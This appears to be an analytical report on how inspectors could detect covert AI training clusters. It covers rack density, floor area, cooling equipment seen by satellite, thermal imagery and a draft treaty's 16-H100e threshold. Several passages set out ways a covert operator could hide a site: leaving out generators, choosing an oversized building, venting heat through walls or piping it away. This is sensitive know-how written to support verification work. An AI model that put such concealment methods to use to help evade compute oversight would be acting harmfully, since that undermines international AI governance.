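The H100e may understate what dense racks can do, because it measures arithmetic and ignores how fast the chips exchange data. Nvidia projects that GB200 racks will train a 1.8-trillion-parameter model four times as fast as the same number of H100s, whereas the H100e rating implies only 2.5 times. If so, 25,000 Blackwell GPUs, in about 350 racks drawing 42 MW, could do the work of 100,000 H100s. Part of the extra gain comes from density, since packing 72 GPUs close together helps them communicate quickly. This is a vendor's projection for one kind of model, but it suggests that dense racks could cut the power needed for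 large training runs by a factor nearer three than two.

### Floor area per megawatt

Let $a$ be the floor area that one computing rack takes up, including its share of the aisles, and $b$ the area of cooling and electrical plant per megawatt. A site with $N$ racks and power $P$ covers $aN + bP$. Since $P = Nd$, where $d$ is the power per rack, the floor area per megawatt is

$$\frac{A}{P} = \frac{a}{d} + b.$$

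Raising the density shrinks the first term and leaves the second alone.

Parshall's estimate for 20,000 H100s gives rough values for $a$ and $b$. If the 4,000 square meters for accelerators hold racks of four servers, $a$ is 6.4 square meters per rack. The 1,000 square meters for cooling make $b$ about 39 square meters per megawatt. At 40.8 kW per rack, the total is 196 square meters per megawatt. Koopmanschap and Barten put a 10 MW facility in roughly 2,000 square meters, or 200 square meters per megawatt, which is almost the same.

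At 120 kW per rack, the formula gives 92 square meters per megawatt, so tripling the density about halves the floor area. Doubling the density to 240 kW would cut the area by only another 29%, and even 600 kW racks would need 50 square meters per megawatt.

The next table applies these values to the 100,000 H100e cluster. The second and third rows are imaginary machines that separate density from efficiency.

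| Hardware | Hall | Cooling plant | Plant's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 chips, 40.8 kW racks | 20,000 m² | 5,000 m² | 20% |
| H100 chips, 120 kW racks | 6,800 m² | 5,000 m² | 42% |
| Blackwell chips, 40.8 kW racks | 10,400 m² | 2,600 m² | 20% |
| Blackwell chips, 120 kW racks (GB200) | 3,500 m² | 2,600 m² | 42% |
| Vera Rubin, 8-bit count | 1,000 m² | 1,100–1,400 m² | over half |

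Density alone cuts the site from 25,000 to 11,800 square meters, and efficiency alone cuts it to 13,000, so the two contribute about equally to the smaller site. Efficiency also shrinks the cooling plant, which density does not.

These areas are rough and probably understate the dense cluster's size. Parshall's figures are minimums that cover accelerators and cooling but not transformers or generators. If the GB200 hall also has to hold support racks in the proportion Vertiv gives, the hall grows to about 6,300 square meters and the site to about 9,000, a bit more than a third of the H100 site's area.

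Measurements from a newly built hall support the same conclusion. In W.Media's *The rack, not the room* (2026), Brendan Dessent, chief executive of Computer Room Solutions, describes measuring the hall. In a traditional hall, he says, a block of racks might run 15 meters, with two or three meters of corridor for power and cooling. At the new site, the racks ran nine meters, the electrical equipment serving them 9.6 meters, and the mechanical equipment another six or seven. Power and cooling had gone from about a seventh of the total length to nearly two thirds.

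Dessent contrasts racks of 4 kW with today's racks of 100 kW. If those figures apply to his two halls, the racks became 25 times as dense, while power per meter of hall, including the plant, rose only about tenfold. This is a single site, and he measured lengths rather than areas, but the pattern matches the formula.

Power and cooling equipment fills the extra space in Vertiv's design. The parts list for 48 computing racks includes eight large battery-backed power supplies and two smaller ones, 24 distribution cabinets, four main switchboards, 12 CDUs and eight chillers of about 1.5 MW each. Air handlers line the walls because the design still removes 28% of the heat by air.

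A covert operator could leave out some of this equipment. Two of the eight chillers are spares, and so is a quarter of the main battery-backed capacity. A training run can restart from a saved copy after a power cut, so the operator might skip the batteries and generators altogether, though the run would lose time. That would save a good deal of space at any density. The operator would still need the transformers and the plant that rejects the heat.

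The second premise of the small-building argument, that fewer racks need a smaller building, is true, but the site shrinks less than the building because chillers and transformers usually stand outdoors. A dense cluster can occupy a modest hall and still need an equipment yard sized for its power.

### Floor space or power supply

A state that wants to avoid new construction would look for an existing building. A warehouse of 10,000 square meters with an electricity supply of 100 W per square meter, which is generous for a warehouse, would have 1 MW in total.

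If we ignore the power for cooling, 1 MW runs about 25 racks of H100 servers, which provide 780 H100e and take up about 200 square meters with their cooling plant. The same megawatt runs eight GB200 racks, which provide about 1,500 H100e and take up about 90 square meters. The first cluster fills 2% of the warehouse and the second 1%, so density saves the operator about 100 square meters in a building that already had 9,800 free. The newer hardware also provides twice the computing on the same power connection, but because of its efficiency rather than its density.

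This warehouse would run out of floor space only if its H100 servers drew about 50 MW, as much as a large electric steel furnace, or if its GB200 racks drew more than 100 MW. An ordinary building cannot get nearly that much power without a new grid connection.

Commercial developers also start from the power supply. Dessent says they have to find the power before they apply for permits. Power alone isn't always enough, though. He once proposed a site to a large cloud company near the coal-fired power stations of Gippsland, in Australia, and the company objected that the fiber-optic network there was too poor. A covert cluster that trains models for a single government would exchange much less data with the outside world, so it could use a site like that.

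Floor space can matter in places that already have plenty of power but little room, such as a spare hall at a declared data center, a factory basement or a tunnel. To use 10 MW, H100 servers need about 2,000 square meters, GB200 racks about 920 and Rubin racks about 700. An operator with only 1,000 square meters free could therefore use all the power with GB200 or Rubin racks, but not with H100 servers. The small-building argument is strongest for such sites, but they are a small share of buildings, and inspectors could list the places with that much power.

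Spare floor can make up for weak cooling, but neither it nor dense racks can make up for missing power.

Weight restricts the choice of building a little further. An H100 rack with four servers weighs about 680 kg, or 700 kg per square meter on the footprint Nvidia recommends. The load under a Vera Rubin rack is about four times that. Designers commonly allow 250 to 500 kg per square meter for office floors, so even the H100 rack needs an engineer's check. If a steel frame spreads a 1.8-tonne Rubin rack over its 6.4 square meters of hall, the load falls to about 280 kg per square meter, which some upper floors could take. The total weight also falls with each generation, from about 2,100 tonnes of racks for the H100 cluster to about 280 for the Rubin one in the 8-bit count. Most warehouses and factories have ground-floor slabs, where weight is rarely a problem.

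### One rack and the 16-H100 line

At the other end of the scale, the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues sets a threshold of 16 H100e or 1,280 GB of accelerator memory, whichever a cluster reaches first. One GB200 rack, with 13.4 TB of memory, has about 11 times the threshold's computing power and 10 times its memory.

Much less than a rack is enough to exceed the threshold. One computing tray has about 10 H100e, so two trays are over it. It takes seven Blackwell GPUs to exceed the threshold, or five with the larger memory of the GB300. In the 8-bit count, two Rubin GPUs are enough.

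The line is based on how long training takes. The draft would prohibit training runs above $10^{24}$ operations, somewhat fewer than it took to train the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, running 8-bit arithmetic at half their peak speed, would need two years for a run of that size. On the same assumptions, a single GB200 rack would need 64 days, and a Rubin rack about 18. So one undeclared rack matters under this agreement, even though it is far smaller than a frontier training cluster.

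The next table lists the floor area and power of the clusters inspectors would be looking for if they searched by building size. Floor area includes the hall and the cooling plant, but power includes only the computing racks.

| Cluster | H100 servers | GB200 hardware |
|---|---|---|
| 16 H100e | 4 m², 20 kW | 1 m², 11 kW |
| 182 H100e (one GB200 rack) | 46 m², 230 kW | 11 m², 120 kW |
| 1,000 H100e | 250 m², 1.3 MW | 61 m², 660 kW |
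| 10,000 H100e | 2,500 m², 13 MW | 610 m², 6.6 MW |
| 100,000 H100e | 25,000 m², 128 MW | 6,100 m², 66 MW |

Size can only rule out buildings that are too small. A cluster that needs 6,100 square meters could be in any building of that size or larger, and denser hardware adds smaller buildings to the list of candidates. In the bottom row, the list includes many warehouses and large shops, but a search that also checked which of them could get 66 MW would eliminate nearly all of them.

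For clusters in the top two rows, physical size was already useless for detection before Blackwell. Two H100 servers reach the 16-H100 threshold and fill half a rack. Six racks of H100 servers match one GB200 rack and would fit in the back room of a shop. Reducing the floor area from 46 square meters to 11 barely changes which buildings could hold the cluster.

Density could help an evader most in the middle rows. At 1,000 H100e, the minimum falls from the size of a small supermarket to that of an apartment. But a cluster in a 61-square-meter workshop would still have to reject 660 kW of heat, and the cooling plant would look far too big for the building. A careful operator would probably choose a larger building than the racks need, where the same plant looks normal. The smallest building that fits is therefore not necessarily the hardest to find, which goes against the third premise of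 the small-building argument.

Detectability scales that count chips also go out of date as chips improve. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that satellites reliably find sites above about 10 MW, which they equate with roughly 10,000 H100e. At the GB200's efficiency, 10 MW of racks provide about 15,000 H100e, and at Rubin's they provide 28,000 to 35,000 in the 8-bit count. A Rubin site just under 10 MW can therefore hold about three times as much computing as the scale suggests, even if its racks are no denser than before.

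Scher and colleagues expect the 16-H100 threshold to be hard to enforce, and they chose it partly because a lower one would be harder. They suggest states could instead consolidate their chips in stages, starting with clusters above 100,000 H100e in the first 10 days, then those above 10,000 in the next 30, and smaller ones later. Inspectors could look for buildings in the early stages. They would depend on sales records, police powers and whistleblowers to find single racks, since a rack that needs 11 square meters could be in almost any building with 120 kW of spare power.

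## Cooling plant as seen by satellite

A cluster that draws more than a few megawatts normally needs large cooling equipment outdoors, where commercial satellites can photograph it. Once analysts know where a site is, they can usually estimate its power from these photographs to within a factor of about 1.4. Finding a site without a tip is much harder. Rack density makes little difference to either task.

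### Towers, chillers and dry coolers from above

Cooling towers are the easiest cooling plant to recognize. Each is a large rectangular block with a few big round fan openings on top, and operators usually set them in rows or square clusters. An air-cooled chiller is a long box, shaped roughly like a shipping container, with many small fans in a grid. A dry cooler also has rows of small fans on a long frame. Only the chiller has compressors, but they sit below the fans or at one end, so the two machines may be impossible to tell apart in a photograph from above. Water-cooled chillers usually stand indoors, out of satellite view.

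The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends images with a resolution of 50 cm or finer, meaning that each pixel covers at most 50 cm of ground from side to side. The small fans on chillers usually become distinct only in images finer than 30 cm. Epoch AI also prefers images of 30 cm or finer for counting fans. The free images from Sentinel-2, a European satellite program, have 10 m pixels.

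The table shows how many pixels various objects span. The tower fan's size is that of a fan at a Google site in Omaha, Nebraska, and the other sizes are round, typical figures.

| Object | Size | 10 m pixels | 50 cm pixels | 30 cm pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data hall | 100 m | 10 | 200 | 330 |
| Air-cooled chiller | 12 m | 1 | 24 | 40 |
| Cooling-tower fan | 5.5 m | under 1 | 11 | 18 |
| Chiller fan | 0.9 m | under 1 | 2 | 3 |

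Free satellite images are good enough to find a large roof or a patch of bare ground, but not to identify the cooling plant. Paid images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer. At $15, one pass over all of China would cost about $144 million, though the cheapest images may be too coarse for counting fans. An inspectorate could save most of that by skipping deserts and mountains. Governments with their own reconnaissance satellites would not need to buy images, but either way someone would still have to examine them.

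Data centers, warehouses and factories can all have big, pale, flat roofs. Epoch AI identifies data centers by the combination of cooling equipment around the building or on its roof, a row of backup generators along its side, and a substation nearby. The generators are box-shaped like the cooling units but have no fans on top. According to the Federation of American Scientists, a large building with only trucks and loading bays along its edges is probably a warehouse.

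Substations are a less reliable sign. In the United States they are usually open gray lots with transformers and steel frames. In China and the United Arab Emirates they are often inside plain buildings, and a substation next to a data hall may serve another customer. A covert operator could also share a factory's substation and, as noted earlier, do without generators, but cooling is harder to give up than either.

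### From fans to megawatts

Epoch AI studies cooling equipment mainly to estimate a site's power. Jean-Stanislas Denain, a senior researcher there, told 404 Media that the group often has little other information about power, and that it can work out the site's computing capacity and cost from that figure.

The group collected specifications for hundreds of cooling products and fitted a statistical model to them. The model predicts a unit's cooling capacity from its type, the number and diameter of its fans, and the floor area it covers. Two formulas then turn capacity into power:

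$$\text{IT power} = \frac{\text{capacity per unit} \times \text{number of units}}{\text{cooling overhead}}$$

$$\text{Facility power} = \text{IT power} \times \text{peak PUE}$$

The cooling overhead accounts for the heat that the plant must remove from power supplies and lighting. Peak PUE is the PUE at full capacity, and it tends to be higher than the yearly average because cooling uses the most power on hot days. Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for everyone else, unless it has better evidence. Total cooling capacity should lie between IT power and facility power, so the overhead should lie between 1 and the peak PUE.

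One building at Google's Omaha site has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 m across. From these, the model gives a total cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, or about 30 MW per tower. A permit document states that the towers can handle 144,480 gallons of water a minute. By an industry convention, 3 gallons a minute correspond to 4,396 watts of heat, so the permit implies

$$\frac{144{,}480}{3} \times 4{,}396 \text{ W} \approx 211.7 \text{ MW}.$$

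The two figures differ by less than 1%. This confirms the step from fans to cooling capacity, but the step from capacity to IT power is much less accurate. With an overhead between 1 and 1.2, the formula gives 175 to 210 MW of IT power, while Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* puts each building at 79 MW. Epoch AI evidently relied on other evidence or treated much of the towers' capacity as spare. An inspector using only the photograph and the formula would have overestimated the building's IT power by a factor of more than two.

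Elsewhere the model has done better. Product specifications suggest that true capacity could be double or half the prediction, depending on how the operator runs the equipment, but Epoch AI's estimates were nearly perfect in the two cases where it learned the true cooling capacity. Where it had some other reference value, such as an estimate from the number of chips, the model's results were between 77% and 118% of that value. These results somewhat overstate the model's accuracy, because Epoch AI had tuned it on the same reference data. Overall, Epoch AI judges that 80% of its IT power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, which for an estimate of 100 MW is a range of 71 to 140 MW.

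Mistaking the type of equipment causes much larger errors. Epoch AI once applied its cooling-tower model to Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin and got 1.5 GW, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. The machines were air-cooled condensers, which release heat without evaporating water.

Evaporation lets a cooling tower remove far more heat per fan than dry equipment can. At Omaha, each square meter of fan opening accounts for about 0.63 MW of cooling. If a 1.5 MW dry chiller has 24 fans, each 0.9 m across, the figure is only about 0.1 MW. Treating dry equipment as a tower can therefore inflate an estimate about sixfold. At Fairwater, the size of the building was a sign of an error. Dense racks make that kind of check weaker because they make high power plausible in a small building.

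Epoch AI reduces such errors by comparing sources. For the Abilene site, it compared six estimates of facility power per building, ranging from 139 to 190 MW, and settled on 147 MW. Some of the estimates came from direct reports and others from its cooling and chip models. A covert site would have no public permits or company statements to compare with the images. The Federation of American Scientists reported that Epoch AI's calculations for xAI's Colossus data center in Memphis, Tennessee, ranged from roughly 200 to 500 MW, while the published capacity was 300 MW.

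Errors of that size would matter little to an inspector enforcing a limit of 16 H100e, because a suspicious building deserves a visit whether it can cool 10 MW or 15 MW.

### The same towers with different chips

In late 2024 Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued that satellite images were of limited use for tracking the spread of AI computing. According to the Federation of American Scientists, they thought the number of chips, their type and their power consumption were hard to determine from images. The Federation accepts that images cannot show the chips but argues that they can help check construction and roughly estimate capacity.

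Epoch AI's results have since resolved much of the doubt about power, at least for known sites. The doubt about chips remains, as Google's Omaha site shows. The three buildings now running there each have 79 MW of IT power, but Epoch AI estimates that they hold about 40,000, 48,000 and 111,000 H100e, because Google filled the later ones with newer chips. It projects two more buildings of the same power, with about 300,000 and 400,000 H100e. An analyst who knew only the power of the first and last buildings could not tell that the last had ten times the computing capacity of the first.

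When Epoch AI lacks hardware details, it infers the chips from the owner, the opening date and purchase records. This works for Google, but an inspector assessing a covert cluster would know neither the owner's purchases nor the opening date and would have to assume the newest chips the state could have obtained. The resulting estimate of computing power would be an upper limit, which would rise with each new generation of chips even if the cooling plant stayed the same.

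Visible cooling equipment also does not show whether a site is running. SynMax's *From Land Clearing to Thermal Signatures* describes a 50 MW building at the Vineland data center campus that had all its rooftop cooling in place in March 2026. Its reported start date was October 2025, but SynMax, which sells this kind of monitoring, concluded from thermal images that the building was not operating.

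### Watching a site and finding one

The Federation of American Scientists tested satellite images on two sites whose locations were public. One was a data center in Ajman, United Arab Emirates, for which the developer Khazna planned 20 halls of 5 MW each on 100,000 square meters. That is 1,000 square meters per megawatt, about five times the minimum calculated earlier for H100 servers.

An image from May 2024 shows only two fenced construction yards and some temporary storage units on the land. On 14 October, a free image at 10 m resolution showed the outline of the site and disturbed ground. Khazna announced the next day that construction had begun, which the image confirmed. On 21 April 2025 the company said that the steel structures were complete, but an image from 3 April shows that builders had not finished the foundations. The steel seems to have neared completion only around August.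 Khazna first promised to open the site by the third quarter of 2025. It later moved the end of the first phase to December 2026, which fits the images much better.

At Colossus, the task was to identify equipment. The local utility had published one substation's capacity as 150 MW. A newer substation on the site was about the same size, so the analyst inferred that it could also supply about 150 MW, which matched the utility's figures. Gas turbines could also be counted. xAI had been offered permits for 15 temporary turbines, but aerial photographs showed 35 by April 2025. After public complaints, the company began removing the extra ones, and a satellite image from October showed 12.

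The Federation concludes from this work that satellite images are better for tracking construction than for discovering sites. Construction changes a wide stretch of ground over many months. A finished data center hardly changes, its building may be too generic to recognize, and a smaller one may occupy part of an existing commercial or industrial building. The conclusion rests on a trained analyst's judgment, since neither case involved a search for an unknown site. It is still a problem for inspectors, because a state that wanted secrecy could convert an old hall instead of building a new one. Inspectors would then have to notice a new row of coolers beside an old roof, which requires dated images at 50 cm resolution or better.

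Epoch AI's own discoveries mostly fit this view. The New York Times alerted the group to Amazon data centers in Mississippi. Epoch's analysts knew that some were in Madison County, so they scanned free images of the county, noticed a large area of freshly cleared land, and matched the buildings there to an Amazon data center they had already identified in Indiana. While looking for a Meta site in a business park in New Albany, Ohio, they also came across Amazon and Microsoft sites. Analysts can evidently find unknown sites in images when the search area is a county or a business park. In Mississippi they also relied on freshly cleared land and a known building design, which a covert site might lack.

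Epoch AI's catalog has grown quickly. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) described an earlier data set that covered 10 to 20% of AI supercomputer capacity. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (November 2025) presented a new catalog of 13 large US sites with 2.5 million H100 equivalents, or about 15% of the world total. By 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that it covered 46% of deployed AI computing, with a 90% confidence interval of 30 to 79%.

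Coverage has therefore roughly tripled in 13 months. But the catalog favors large sites that opened in 2024 or later, and most of its sites are in the United States, where companies publicize their projects and local governments publish permits. The missing half is not necessarily hidden, because Epoch AI has put less effort into sites below 100 MW, and it says that many such sites could together hold a significant amount of computing. The percentage measures how much openly built computing a small research group can document, so it doesn't show how likely the group is to find a cluster whose owner is hiding it.

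Software could examine far more buildings than analysts can, but the Federation of American Scientists considers automated detection of data centers mostly conceptual so far, partly because they are hard to distinguish from other industrial buildings. *Toward Seasonal Guidelines for Robust Deep-Learning Sentinel-2 Building Detection* (2026) reports that large warehouse halls are relatively easy to detect in free 10 m images, apart from some confusion with surrounding pavement. A program could list a country's large roofs, but an inspector would still need to find out what the buildings contained.

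*Infra-Bench CLS* (Guthrie, Oughton and colleagues, 2026) tested how well image-recognition models classify infrastructure in free satellite images. Each image covered 600 by 600 meters and had a known facility at its center, such as an airport, a wastewater plant or a data center. The best model reached an F1 score of 77.6% on data centers, the third-best result among ten classes. F1 combines the share of the model's data center labels that are correct with the share of real data centers it finds. Scores for many classes of power equipment were between 27.5% and 46.2%, so substations would be little help at this resolution.

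A score of 77.6% is impressive for images in which a whole chiller takes up one pixel. But the test had no warehouse class and did not require the model to search open territory. The labels also came from OpenStreetMap, which volunteers edit, so the test included only data centers that somebody had already recognized. The model would presumably perform worse on disguised sites.

### The 10 MW line

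The most specific public claim about how small a site satellites can find is based on a classifier that the AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer released in 2025. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it found every data center in the sample with a capacity above 10 MW and missed the four below, which had capacities of 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 MW. A note describes one of the 0.5 MW sites as a small university cluster.

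The claim about small sites therefore rests on four of them. A classifier with an even chance of finding each one would miss all four one time in 16. The sample also had no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the true limit could lie anywhere in that range. Above 10 MW, the strength of the result depends on the number of sites in the sample, which Koopmanschap and Barten do not state. If there were 20, a classifier that misses one large site in seven would still find them all about one time in 22. They also give no false-alarm rate, which an inspector would need to estimate how many innocent buildings the classifier would flag. They acknowledge that their 10,000 H100e figure rests on a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

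The argument for the line is based on cooling equipment. At 10,000 H100e, or about 10 MW, a site needs large water-cooled chillers with cooling towers, which make economic sense only above 5 to 10 MW. Such a site needs a 2,000-square-meter building, and an array of towers beside a building that size would be unusual. In a US survey, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square meters had a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones.

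At 1,000 H100e, the site would more likely use air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. Central chillers serve 3% of US commercial buildings and 19% of commercial floor space. At 100 H100e, everything fits into a 12-meter container with a few ordinary condensers outside. Similar-looking packaged air-conditioning units serve 43% of commercial buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten see nothing distinctive for a satellite to find at this size.

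The last step is convincing, but the one between 10,000 and 1,000 H100e is less clear. In the survey, about 3% of commercial buildings have a chiller and about 3% of smaller ones have a cooling tower, so neither is more remarkable than the other. The 10 MW site must therefore stand out because of how much cooling plant it has relative to the building. Even at 3%, a country with a million commercial buildings of the smaller size would have 30,000 with a tower. The survey also covers only commercial buildings, while cooling towers are ordinary equipment at factories and refineries.

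A large site may have no cooling towers. Abilene, at 147 MW per building, uses air-cooled chillers, as does Vertiv's design for 48 GB200 racks. Google's seven towers at Omaha serve 79 MW of IT power, or about 11 MW each, so a 10 MW site with towers that size might need only one. A single tower is much less obvious than the array that Koopmanschap and Barten describe.

Counting switches and storage toward the power also changes the conversion from 10 MW to 10,000 H100e. At the earlier figure of 1.42 kW per H100e, 10 MW of IT power supports a complete H100 cluster of about 7,000 H100e. For the three GB200 designs compared earlier, it supports 11,800 to 12,700 H100e, less than the 15,000 for computing racks alone. Epoch AI's *CoreWeave Marble NC* lists a similar ratio for a real site, with 43,000 H100e at 36 MW, or about 12,000 per 10 MW. If the 10 MW refers to facility power instead, a peak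 PUE of 1.4 reduces the 12,000 to about 8,500.

| IT power | Expected plant | Complete H100 cluster | Complete GB200 cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 MW | Cooling towers or many chillers | 7,000 H100e | 12,000 H100e |
| 1 MW | One or a few air-cooled chillers | 700 H100e | 1,200 H100e |
| 0.1 MW | A few ordinary condensers | 70 H100e | 120 H100e |

Blackwell raises the computing that fits below the 10 MW line by about 70%, because it is more efficient, not because it is denser. Even the sites Clymer's classifier missed could be important. The 3.2 MW site would hold about 3,800 H100e if filled with GB200 hardware. Under the assumptions behind the draft treaty's threshold, a cluster of that size could complete a prohibited training run of $10^{24}$ operations in about three days.

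All of this assumes that the operator does not try to hide the plant. If the operator does, Koopmanschap and Barten judge that nobody could fully rule out a hidden facility even at 10,000 to 100,000 H100e, though they think a facility at the upper end of that range would be difficult to conceal.

### Large plant beside a small building

If density makes a site stand out from above, it should be because the cooling plant is unusually large for the hall. By the floor areas worked out earlier, 10 MW of H100 servers fill a hall of about 1,570 square meters, and 10 MW of GB200 racks fill one of about 530. Both need about 390 square meters of cooling plant. The plant's area is therefore a quarter of the hall's with H100 servers and nearly three quarters with GB200 racks, which would look odd.

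Even the less dense site looks odd to anyone who estimates its cooling capacity. At 100 W per square meter, a 10 MW plant could cool 100,000 square meters of offices, about 64 times the area of the H100 hall and 190 times that of the GB200 hall. A rule that flags the dense site but not ordinary buildings would almost certainly flag the less dense one too.

The mismatch also shrinks if the operator chooses a bigger building than the racks need, so density helps the inspector only when the hall is just large enough for the racks. If either cluster were in a 10,000-square-meter warehouse, an inspector would see the same roof and the same 10 MW of cooling. That is ten times what offices of that size would need, so the site could still attract attention, but a cold store or chemical plant might need as much.

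Liquid cooling may make the plant look more ordinary. With 45 °C coolant, a site in a cool climate can use dry coolers instead of cooling towers, which are the clearest sign in Koopmanschap and Barten's account when they appear in a group. Dry coolers for 10 MW would still form a long row of fans, visible in 30 cm images. An analyst might mistake them for chillers, but the number of units matters more than their type when deciding whether to send inspectors.

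Amazon's standard data centers are harder to assess from satellite images because they have no obvious cooling fans outside. Epoch AI says that such a building can hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips, Amazon's own AI accelerators, and that its cooling model does not cover the design. If each chip and its share of the server draw 500 W, 20,000 chips draw 10 MW, the threshold above which satellites are supposed to find every site.

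Air can carry the heat out of these buildings through openings that are hard to see from directly above. Removing 10 MW with air that warms by 15 K takes about 550 cubic meters of air per second. At an air speed of 2.5 meters per second, that requires 220 square meters of intake openings and about the same area of exhaust openings. A building 100 meters square and 8 meters high has 3,200 square meters of wall, so the intakes and exhausts would each take up about 7% of it.

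Epoch AI expects this design to become less viable as power density rises. That seems likely for commercial sites, and it is good evidence for the equipment argument, since density would push the plant outdoors. But higher density doesn't physically require outdoor plant. GB200 racks could also run in such a building with the liquid-to-air units described earlier, so an operator who valued secrecy over cost could keep using the design.

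Analysts can still recognize Amazon's buildings because the company repeats the design, and at the Madison County site long rows of backup generators run alongside the halls. A covert operator would have no reason to copy a known design and could leave out the generators. Photographs taken at an angle from aircraft might reveal the openings in the walls, but the suspected state can close its airspace.

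## Waste heat in thermal images, underground and under water

A covert operator can house a cluster in an ordinary-looking building, but the computers still turn nearly all their electricity into heat, which has to leave the site. A cluster that draws 10 MW gives off about 10 MW of heat, whether it fills 245 racks of H100 servers or 83 GB200 racks.

### Where the heat comes out

An operator can vent less heat by storing it for a while or putting it to use, as Judge (2026) mentions in *Data centers face new scrutiny over heat island effect*, an analysis for the data center advisory firm Uptime Institute. Storage soon fills up, though. One day of heat from a 10 MW cluster would warm about 10,000 cubic meters of water, or four Olympic pools, by 20 °C.

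Reusing waste heat changes where it is released and at what temperature. Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Recasting AI Data Centers as Engines for Carbon Removal*, describe the waste heat of AI data centers as continuous but low-grade (too cool for many industrial uses). They study whether heat pumps could raise its temperature enough to power machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air. The electricity used by the heat pumps would also end up as heat.

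Liquid cooling gives the operator more choice about where to release the heat. To carry 10 MW, water that warms by 10 °C must flow at about 240 liters a second, which fits through a pipe 40 cm across. Air that warms by 15 °C would need a duct more than 7 meters on each side, even at 10 meters per second. Operators therefore normally release hot air at the building, but they can pipe the same heat some distance away in water, as district heating networks do for whole towns.

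Many air-cooled halls also pipe their heat to a water loop. That water often needs a chiller before it can release its heat, whereas the 55 °C coolant from a Vera Rubin rack can warm a building or a stream directly. An inspector who sees a cool roof would therefore have to check the surroundings before clearing the building.

Scher and Thiergart considered whether liquid cooling might reveal the newest chips. They thought that AI sites might well have distinguishable cooling, but that a determined state could hide the difference fairly easily. They did not test this. Their argument covers only the difference between AI sites and other data centers, and hiding that difference would not remove the heat.

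### What a thermal satellite measures

A thermal satellite records infrared radiation from surfaces such as roofs, metal casings and bare ground, not the temperature of the air above them. A plume of warm air is almost transparent at these wavelengths, so the satellite mainly detects the fans, grilles and coils that the plume has warmed.

The free thermal images are coarse. *Downscaling land surface temperature data using edge detection* (2026), a paper on sharpening such images, lists a resolution of 100 m per pixel for the thermal sensors on the US satellites Landsat 8 and 9, and 70 m for the ECOSTRESS instrument on the International Space Station. It also reports that each Landsat satellite returns to a site every 16 days. That is about 23 passes a year, some of which are spoiled by clouds.

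The sharpest commercial thermal images, with a resolution of 3.5 m, come from the British company SatVu. Its first satellite, HotSat-1, worked only from June to December 2023, according to ESA's *About HotSat-1*. HotSat-2 launched on 30 March 2026 into an orbit that crosses the equator at noon, according to the World Meteorological Organization's database entry *Satellite*. SatNews' *SatVu Initiates Commercial Operations for HotSat-2 Thermal Satellite* (2026) reported the start of commercial service in June, and SatNews' *SatVu Releases HotSat-3 First Light Images as Thermal Demand Rises* (2026) announced the first images from a third satellite in December. SatVu plans ten satellites that together could revisit a site up to 20 times a day, according to Payload's *SatVu Positions Thermal Imaging as the Missing EO Layer*.

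Pixel size matters because a pixel shows an average over everything inside it. The table shows how much cooling equipment 10 °C warmer than its surroundings would raise the reading, both for the 390 square meters of plant calculated earlier for 10 MW and for a single chiller 12 m long and 2.5 m wide. MODIS is an older NASA instrument whose data researchers have processed to a 500 m grid.

| Sensor | Pixel | One chiller | Plant for 10 MW |
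|---|---|---|---|
| MODIS | 500 m | 0.001 °C | 0.02 °C |
| ECOSTRESS | 70 m | 0.06 °C | 0.8 °C |
| Landsat | 100 m | 0.03 °C | 0.4 °C |
| HotSat-2 | 3.5 m | Up to 10 °C over about 2 pixels | Up to 10 °C over about 32 pixels |

These best cases assume that the whole plant falls inside one pixel of the coarser sensors. A difference of 0.4 °C in a Landsat image could just as easily come from a darker roof or a parking lot. In a HotSat-2 image, the plant would show up as a distinct warm patch.

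Warmer exhaust is only slightly easier to detect if the thermal sensor's pixels are too coarse to resolve the outlet. For the same heat and air speed, air that warms twice as much needs an outlet only half as large, so the average over a large pixel stays the same. Cooling towers are harder to detect because they release most of their heat as water vapor, and their exhaust may be hardly warmer than the surrounding air.

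A running data center stands out more clearly in thermal images taken at night. Around noon, the sun heats every roof and metal casing in the scene. At night those surfaces cool down, while the data center continues to release heat.

### Heat images of working sites

SatVu sells thermal images to investors as a way to check when a data center starts up. The company claims in *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026) that its images often reveal the start days or weeks before public announcements. Its example is a large bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas. According to the company's account, relayed in Lagonsin's *SatVu maps crypto miners' heat from space in Texas* (2026), the image shows heat from rooftop chillers, transformers and electrical yards, and reveals which parts of the campus are active.

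The basic claim is plausible, since chillers and transformers get warm under load, but SatVu has not published how often its analysts judge a site correctly. The Rockdale picture is also weak evidence of speed. SatVu released it in January 2026, when HotSat-1 had been out of service for two years and HotSat-2 had not yet launched, so HotSat-1 probably took it in 2023.

SatVu's *First light, real insight* (2026) reports that the HotSat-2 satellite imaged a Cuban refinery on 25 April, two days before the government announced its first products from domestic crude. A refinery is a much easier target than a data center, though, because its equipment runs at hundreds of degrees.

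In each of these cases, the analysts already had an address. One SatVu scene covers 16 square kilometers, and covering China once would take about 600,000 scenes. Software could discard most of them, but a country has many warm roofs and machines. Thermal images are better suited to checking buildings that analysts already suspect from other evidence, including visible cooling equipment.

Thermal images can show whether a warehouse's new coolers are warm, which an ordinary photograph cannot. If they stay warm every night, in winter as well as summer, they are probably not used for air conditioning, but the building could still be a cold store, a factory with night shifts or a bitcoin mine. The Rockdale image shows why a bitcoin mine is hard to rule out, since it also turns megawatts of electricity into steady heat, even though its chips are useless for training AI models.

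Inspectors could also use thermal images to check declared sites. If an agreement required a state to shut down a 100 MW data center, a warm cooling plant would show that something was still running. SynMax did the same kind of check when it found that a finished 50 MW building at Vineland was idle, as described earlier.

### The dispute over warm land

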